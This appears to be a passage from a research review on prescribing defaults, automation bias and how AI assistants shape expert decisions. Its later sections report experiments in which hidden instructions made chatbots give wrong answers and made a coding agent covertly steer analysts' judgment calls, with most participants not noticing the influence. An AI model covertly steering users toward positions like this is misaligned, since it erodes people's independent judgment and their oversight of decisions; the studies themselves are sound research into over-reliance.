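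The adjusted difference in Michigan was 46 points, six times the figure from the Bronx, partly because the two trials counted different things. Hardly anyone in Michigan had been prescribing exactly 12 doses, so almost every prescription could move to the new number. In the Bronx, 38% of prescriptions at the sites due to change were already for 10 tablets or fewer, so they could not count toward the increase. The gap in average quantity is narrower. Chua and colleagues estimate a 29% reduction in Michigan, while the Bronx reduction of 2.1 tablets is about 7% of the earlier average of 32.

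The rest of the gap may reflect how well each number suited the patients. The Michigan default applied to a single operation, and the service had asked patients how much they used. The Bronx default applied to all conditions, including back pain and arthritis, and doctors who see such varied patients have more reason to overrule a single number. The Bronx default of 10 tablets also seems to have suited some patients badly. It raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points more, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more, among patients who received stronger opioids than among those who received weaker ones. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that some of these patients came back because their pain was undertreated, though the analysis was exploratory.

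Doctors did not always follow the default in either trial. Before the Michigan change, the default was 30 and the average prescription was 22. Afterwards, nearly half of the prescriptions written through the form still differed from the new default. But patients' needs had not changed in October 2020, when the default did, so many doctors had evidently been relying on it at least partly.

A longer record comes from the Yale health system, which lowered its default from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) examined 191,379 operations from then until the end of 2021. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets to 21, and the share of patients who needed a refill stayed between 18% and 20%. Coppersmith and colleagues credit the default,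 but they had no comparison group, and the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20% over the same years. The share of prescriptions below the default also nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. Doctors who simply accepted the default could not have produced that increase, so something else, such as growing concern about addiction, was probably also leading doctors to prescribe less.

### Removing the number

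Lowering the default number in a prescribing system shows that prescriptions follow it, but not what doctors would choose for themselves. Removing the default does show this, because doctors then have to enter a number.

Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, studied an emergency department that removed a default prescription quantity of 20 tablets without telling its staff. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, while the share for fewer rose from 43% to 68% and the share for more rose from 7% to 9%. The median fell from 20 to 15. These changes suggest that 20 had been too many for some patients and too few for others. A lower default would have been unlikely to produce the increase in prescriptions above 20.

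A wider spread in quantities could mean that doctors had begun to consider each patient or, as Santistevan and colleagues note, that each doctor had fallen back on a personal default. If one doctor always prescribes 10 tablets and another always prescribes 20, their combined record could look exactly like that of two doctors who adjust to the patient, both giving 10 for a sprain and 20 for a fracture. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether each doctor's quantities vary with the injury, which the study did not do.

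*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change at a Memphis trauma centre, using records from 2017 and 2018. After the hospital removed a default of 20 tablets, the average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets. Emergency doctors and senior surgeons each cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but surgical residents barely changed theirs. The residents, who are still in training, may have learned from the default that 20 was the normal amount and kept prescribing it out of habit. Lord and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than 20 tablets having suited the residents' patients, because the senior surgeons treated similar patients.

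Each study compared a single hospital before and after the change, at a time when doctors were already becoming more cautious about opioids. The Bronx trial shows how much such a trend can exaggerate an effect. Lord and colleagues also cite two studies in which removing a default made little difference, perhaps because the default had been only 15 tablets. However, a general trend towards smaller prescriptions would not easily explain why larger ones became slightly more common in Santistevan's department, so leaving the box empty probably caused some of the new variety in prescription sizes.

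### Drafts written in advance

AI can now pre-fill whole documents as well as numbers. Suppose an insurer turns on a feature that drafts every letter to a claimant, and a claims officer opens a file and finds a refusal already written. The insurer has set two defaults, one for whether officers use AI and one for what each letter says. An officer who would never have asked for a draft now has to delete it to avoid using it.

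The three channels plausibly have a stronger effect with a drafted letter than with a quantity box. Rewriting a paragraph takes longer than typing 12, a draft in the insurer's own template looks like company policy, and the officer is likely to judge any other letter by how far it departs from the one on the screen. The prescribing trials do not test this. A doctor who sees 30 in the box knows that 12 was possible, but an officer who reads a fluent refusal may not notice that it leaves out the option of a partial payment.

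An empty page would make the officer decide what to say, just as an empty box makes a doctor choose a quantity. Writing from scratch would take the officer perhaps ten minutes longer, while filling in the box takes the doctor only a couple of seconds, so an insurer has a much stronger reason to keep automatic drafts than there is to keep pre-filled quantities.

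## Automation bias: following a recommendation shown before deciding

A recommendation, unlike a default, takes effect only if someone acts on it, so a claims officer who sees "Recommended: pay" still has to choose a button. People often follow such a recommendation even when evidence on the same screen contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

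### How a recommendation turns into a conclusion

Suppose a claim describes a burst pipe, but the pipe had been leaking for months, which the policy excludes. The officer reads the software's recommendation to pay before anything else. They then check the photographs for a reason not to pay, instead of trying to work out what happened to the pipe. They see nothing obvious, so they stop early and never enlarge the picture that shows black mould behind the sink. The wet floor and the plumber's invoice fit the recommendation, so the officer feels they have confirmed it, though a slow leak would also have produced both.

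Experiments support separate parts of this sequence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw an AI's suggestion before judging a defendant's guilt agreed with its mistakes more often than people who judged first. People can also search less for evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction.

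Agreement with the software can make the officer overconfident when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose the officer starts out undecided about whether a claim is valid, and the photographs are four times as likely to look this way if it is. The odds that it is valid are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The software has analysed the same photographs and also recommends paying. If the officer treats its recommendation as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software found nothing in the photographs that the officer had missed, the probability should stay at 80%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists make this kind of mistake, treating an AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent.

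Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors which look like complacency often come from the complicated ways people reason when they are uncertain. An officer who has always found the software reliable has some reason to trust its recommendation when a photograph is ambiguous.

### Commission and omission errors

An officer who pays for the slow leak because the software recommended payment makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software normally highlights suspicious invoices but fails to highlight one with an altered date, and the officer, who has come to rely on the highlighting, misses the alteration.

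In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and said what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

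According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them showed the opposite. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

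The aid still improved students' results overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20% of events, assuming that students did not become more careful as it got worse.

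Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the errors well, since students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often did make fewer errors, but students also made more errors if they felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Professional pilots can make commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, yet they wrote afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

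The pilots may have failed to look at the other signs, or looked and given them too little weight. To test which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer and the engine gauges indicated a fire in different engines. Each student made 18 choices, and was told each time how reliable both sources were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and usually followed the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to check the other signs. Responding to a written scenario is very different from flying, but the result fits the idea that much of the harm from a recommendation occurs because people stop looking for other evidence too early.

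In a further simulator experiment with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced commission or omission errors. Teaching students about both types of error lowered commission errors to 2.6 out of six, from 3.8 with ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. Omission errors are harder to guard against because no message appears to prompt a check. Romeo and Conti describe image-search experiments in which people likewise had more trouble catching targets the AI had missed than catching its false alarms.

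### Wrong advice in medicine

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and reviewed 74, from healthcare and other fields. They estimated that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. For example, if doctors got 20% of cases wrong without advice, they would get about 25% wrong with wrong advice.

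Some later experiments found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

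These figures are not directly comparable with the 26%, because they contrast wrong advice with right advice. Some of the gap comes from good suggestions, which may have lifted the inexperienced readers well above what they could do alone. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably also had an effect. Romeo and Conti describe another experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

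More recent studies show effects of varying size:

- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave radiology residents estimates of cancer risk that were right for 150 readings and deliberately wrong for another 150. The residents chose the correct next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the decline.
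- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved without any, which is better evidence of harm than a comparison with right advice. Right advice made a correct decision ten times more likely, a figure that probably refers to the odds.
- A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found automation bias among physicians who used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help with diagnosis.

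All of these tests used simulated cases, and researchers usually included far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. A clinician who meets one error in a thousand cases might be even less likely to notice it, or might have other safeguards, such as a colleague who knows the patient. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice changes professional decisions, but they cannot show how often it harms patients.

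### Showing the system's reasons

Romeo and Conti found that explaining a system's recommendations often makes people more comfortable with the system without helping them notice its mistakes. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

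When a system recommends a wrong answer, the explanation it shows usually supports that answer. An officer who hesitates over "Recommended: pay" may stop hesitating after reading "similar to 312 claims paid last year", although the sentence gives them nothing to check. Some people also take the fact that there is an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap does not establish that the AI's reasoning was sound.

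Explaining recommendations in more detail does not reliably prevent automation bias. In an experiment on choosing job candidates with 1,403 participants, complex explanations required more mental effort and made the information harder to use. But very simple explanations also misled people in a study where 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants. In another experiment, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions with several types of explanation, none of which significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations.

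Explanations can help when they let a person compare the answer with something they can see or already know. The path that Vasconcelos and colleagues drew on their mazes allowed this comparison. In the claims office, "covered under section 4.2" would be a more useful explanation than a count of similar claims, because the officer can read section 4.2 and see that it excludes slow leaks. Knowledge of the subject helps for the same reason. When researchers gave 40 students relevant financial knowledge alongside an AI's loan assessments, the students relied less on its wrong predictions.

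More checking does not always produce better decisions. In a hiring experiment with 93 people, participants who saw a single matching score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but the two groups made decisions of about the same quality.

### People who reject good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong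 judgement.

In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The fact-checkers in the other experiment also responded too little to the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, yet they made less effort when the AI seemed confident. A person can therefore look less carefully because advice is available and then underuse it.

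Several studies of officials and professionals found no general tendency to follow AI. In research on decisions about teachers' jobs in the Netherlands, participants followed advice selectively. Among teachers with similarly low scores, they were more inclined to end the contracts of those with Moroccan-sounding names than of those with Dutch names. Experiments with 124 police officers and with 114 people making mental health diagnoses also found that participants mainly accepted recommendations that matched their own views. Romeo and Conti reply that such studies do not explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice from a system they dislike. In an X-ray experiment, for instance, radiologists rated the quality of advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but still relied on it.

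The disagreement may arise partly because people form opinions at different points. A police officer who has investigated burglaries for years may have a view before seeing the recommendation, and will notice if the recommendation conflicts with it. A trainee looking at an unfamiliar scan may have no view for the AI to contradict. Romeo and Conti's search also favoured papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so the papers they collected are a poor guide to how common each pattern is in ordinary work.

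### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

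In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also used advice roughly as a sensible person would. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human.

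Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

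The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds, and about 45% of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 advised rounds in all. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed. If so, someone who identified the plane correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

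The experiment also differs from the claims office in that participants always gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. It therefore measures how easily advice can change a judgement, but not how the same people would behave if the advice came first.

### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) tested whether the label "AI" matters when everything else is identical. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist stating which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct part, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from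 either a colleague or an AI, then asked the teacher to give their own.

The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the deserved one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points for suggestions from a colleague and 1.6 for those from the AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

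Teachers thus deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when it was strict. The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even when a harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place, although the checklist made the right mark easy to work out. Anchoring on the suggested mark probably explains much of this, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some teachers may instead have disagreed with the checklist.

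The teachers deferred to the AI even though they generally rated it as less able, less fair and less responsible than a human colleague. In an interview reported by Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem more competent. But the teachers rated the AI after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

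The radiologists who disliked AI advice but relied on it anyway, and the students who underestimated their flight aid, showed a similar mismatch. Staff who say in an employer's survey that they distrust the software may still not check it.

### Telling over-reliance from sensible reliance

Following advice is sensible if the adviser is usually the better judge, so a high rate of agreement is not enough to show over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues classify each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. In the claims office, the four outcomes look like this:

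| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use: a valid claim gets paid | Possible algorithm aversion: a valid claim gets stopped |
| **Advice is wrong** | Possible over-reliance: an excluded claim gets paid | Correct rejection: an excluded claim gets stopped |

The word "possible" matters in both cases because a wrong decision can still be reasonable. Over-reliance means accepting an output that one should have rejected or checked. If a forged invoice is good enough to fool any officer, paying it is a mistake but not a sign of over-reliance. Skitka's students, however, could have caught the errors, because the gauges were on the screen and they knew the gauges were always right. Similarly, an officer who stops a valid claim may have found a real inconsistency that later turned out to be harmless.

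Measuring the effect of advice also requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes for the better and for the worse. Average accuracy can hide both kinds of change. In one experiment it describes, 20 people scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy decisions were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The AI could have changed hardly any decisions, or it could have corrected about as many as it made wrong.

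Asking people to record a first decision makes them think before they see the recommendation, which removes part of the condition under study. An employer who wants to know how staff behave when the recommendation comes first could instead hide it on a random sample of cases and compare the results with cases where it was shown.

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse. Suppose the software recommends paying 1,000 claims, of which 950 are valid and 50 are not. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 50 mistakes. A more sceptical officer stops half of the invalid claims but also 4% of the valid ones. That leaves 25 invalid claims paid and 38 valid claims stopped, a total of 63 mistakes. The sceptical officer would make fewer mistakes than the first only by stopping fewer than about 2.6% of the valid claims.

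Counting mistakes treats them all as equally serious, which they rarely are. If paying an invalid claim costs the insurer $5,000 and wrongly stopping a valid one costs $500 in extra work and apologies, the sceptical officer saves the insurer $125,000 and costs it $19,000. On these figures, the insurer should prefer the sceptical officer, even though that officer makes more mistakes. The 38 families whose valid claims were stopped might prefer the other officer.

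## AI assistants that answer on request and frame the analysis

The decision aids in most of these experiments advised on one kind of question. An officer with a fraud score, for example, still has to read the policy to find out whether it covers slow leaks. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude will answer that question, estimate a fair price for the repair, draft the letter and comment on the officer's reasoning. The officer can therefore hand over any part of a decision as soon as it becomes difficult.

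An assistant can also choose how to approach a question. If the officer asks whether a plumber's invoice is reasonable, the assistant might compare it with the average price of a burst-pipe repair in the area. It could instead compare the work on the invoice with the damage in the photographs. An officer who carefully checks the average is still relying on a comparison that the assistant picked.

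### Handing over reasoning questions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could hand over questions to an AI whenever they liked. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person gives a tool one part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, as when using a calculator.

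Their experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with the chat could ignore it and type any answer. They opened it for just over half of the questions.

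People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include questions for which they never opened the chat. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Participants who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Sources cite two figures for how often people accept the assistant's wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time, which news reports such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* round to 80%. The other figure, 73.2%, pools all the experiments, including groups that had a time limit or earned money for right answers. In the remaining pooled cases, participants rejected the wrong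 answer and either found the right one (19.7%) or gave a different wrong one (7.1%).

Both figures overstate how often the assistant caused a wrong answer, because the tempting answer was the intuitive one and many participants would have given it anyway. When the assistant's advice was wrong, participants were 14.3 percentage points less accurate than people working alone, although they opened the chat for only 52.8% of those questions. If the chat made no difference when it stayed closed, dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives a rough estimate of 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. By the same method, right advice added about 46.

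Shaw and Nave identify surrender by the answer people gave, not how they reached it. Someone who read the assistant's explanation, worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the assistant would still count. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people's answers depended on the assistant than that people stopped thinking.

### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a question that everyone answered without the assistant. Among people who used the chat at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants did not open the chat more often under the limit, but those who used it and got correct advice did far better in 30 seconds than people working alone with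 unlimited time.

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chat's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed the chat's right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

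| Share of questions answered correctly | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Bonuses and feedback improved results in every column, but they improved unaided answers most. Compared with working unaided, wrong advice lowered results by 12 points in the group without bonuses and by 19 points in the group with them. The unaided figures in the third experiment come from a single question per person, so the larger drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the drop shrank.

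The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and an employer can provide money much more easily than feedback. For example, a claims officer may not learn that a payment was wrong until months later, if at all.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to.

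### Losing the answer "I don't know"

A person who hands a question to an AI assistant also hands over the decision about whether anyone knows enough to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a weak model that the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

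In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers and found a larger gap, 44% compared with 3%. A follow-up to the second experiment also measured confidence. When participants were not paid for accuracy, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 if they worked alone and 76 if they had the assistant.

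The next experiment included groups that gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder at every question. The results for all four groups were:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Assistant, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No assistant, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
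| Assistant, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Some people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. If people had consulted the assistant only when they had no idea, the share of right answers would have stayed at about 28%, but it fell to 11%. With money at stake, participants consulted the assistant less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Even so, on the figures in the table, people with the assistant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

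In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw none. The advice therefore made people less likely to decline even when they hadn't asked for it.

### Whether rigged assistants are a guide to good ones

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose usual assistant answers film questions correctly has a reason to believe its next answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on five of the six questions, though all three failed on the sixth, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

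A rigged assistant can show what people do with a wrong answer that looks like a right one. It can't show how often a good assistant will produce one, or whether having the assistant is worthwhile overall. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough calculation of the overall effect. If the assistant is right on a share q of the questions, average accuracy is

71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q)

When q is above about 36%, this is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would be 69%, about 23 points higher than without it, even though people would do worse than they would alone in the 5% of cases where the assistant is wrong.

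The calculation assumes that people treat a good assistant as they treated the rigged one. They would probably consult a good one more often and check it less, which would raise the average further but make its rare mistakes harder to catch. As in the medical experiments, wrong advice was far more common than in ordinary use, making up half of all answers. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than calculated, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

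### An analysis with coin flips behind it

Professionals have to make some choices with two defensible answers, unlike puzzles and film questions, which have right answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these choices themselves when an AI agent does the rest of the work. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

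Fifty people trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action brings about, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data described an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the farms had joined. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

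- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs
- whether to compare farms at one point in time, with statistical adjustments, or compare how they changed
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that joined or on all members
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers.

Each of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farms in the service now produce 8% more than similar farms outside it, but already produced 6% more before the service began. Comparing the two groups today gives an effect of 8%. Comparing how much each group has changed, which is called difference-in-differences, gives about 2%. The board would expand the service based on the first estimate but close it based on the second.

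A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share who chose a given option rose from roughly 14% when the agent favoured the other one to 86% when it favoured that option, a difference of 72 percentage points. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

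A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, and its effect was much weaker. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard.

The agent may have affected the recommendation mainly through the four earlier choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service knowing only which way the agent had leaned on those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and with only 50 participants, the improvement is about ten recommendations at most.

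### What the analysts said afterwards

When they explained their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The Transmitter describes a similar result from an experiment without AI, in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents were influenced by those prices as much as students were, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

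The 15% also has a more innocent explanation. An analyst asked why they used difference-in-differences will normally give a statistical reason, not the name of whoever suggested it. Someone who accepts a good argument has also deliberated to some extent. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that even the participants the agent persuaded had usually heard only one side, as it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In most decisions, the agent also stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, which could have anchored the participant's judgment. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

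### Limits of the trial

The main reason for caution is that the agent had a hidden instruction to advocate. An ordinary agent might have weaker preferences, or mention the alternative without being asked. But it would still have preferences. Without the instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one, but it is less effective when done late. The delay casts little doubt on a 72-point effect, but it is a reason to treat the weaker results cautiously. The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have had firm views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

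IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which followed 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science hiring test, found that expertise did help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less. These results are compatible because an expert can recognise an invalid solution, and Anthropic's trial did not contain any.

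The participants also had good reason to value the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to do the same task without AI, and six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. People who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it, so the agent may not be the only cause of these results.

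When both options are defensible, a single analyst can often choose by coin toss without harm, since another competent person could have chosen either one. But the board would be making a decision about its members' money based on a choice that nobody had considered from both sides. A colleague checking the analysis for mistakes would not find the problem, because the code and the arithmetic could all be correct.

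### Formal and real authority

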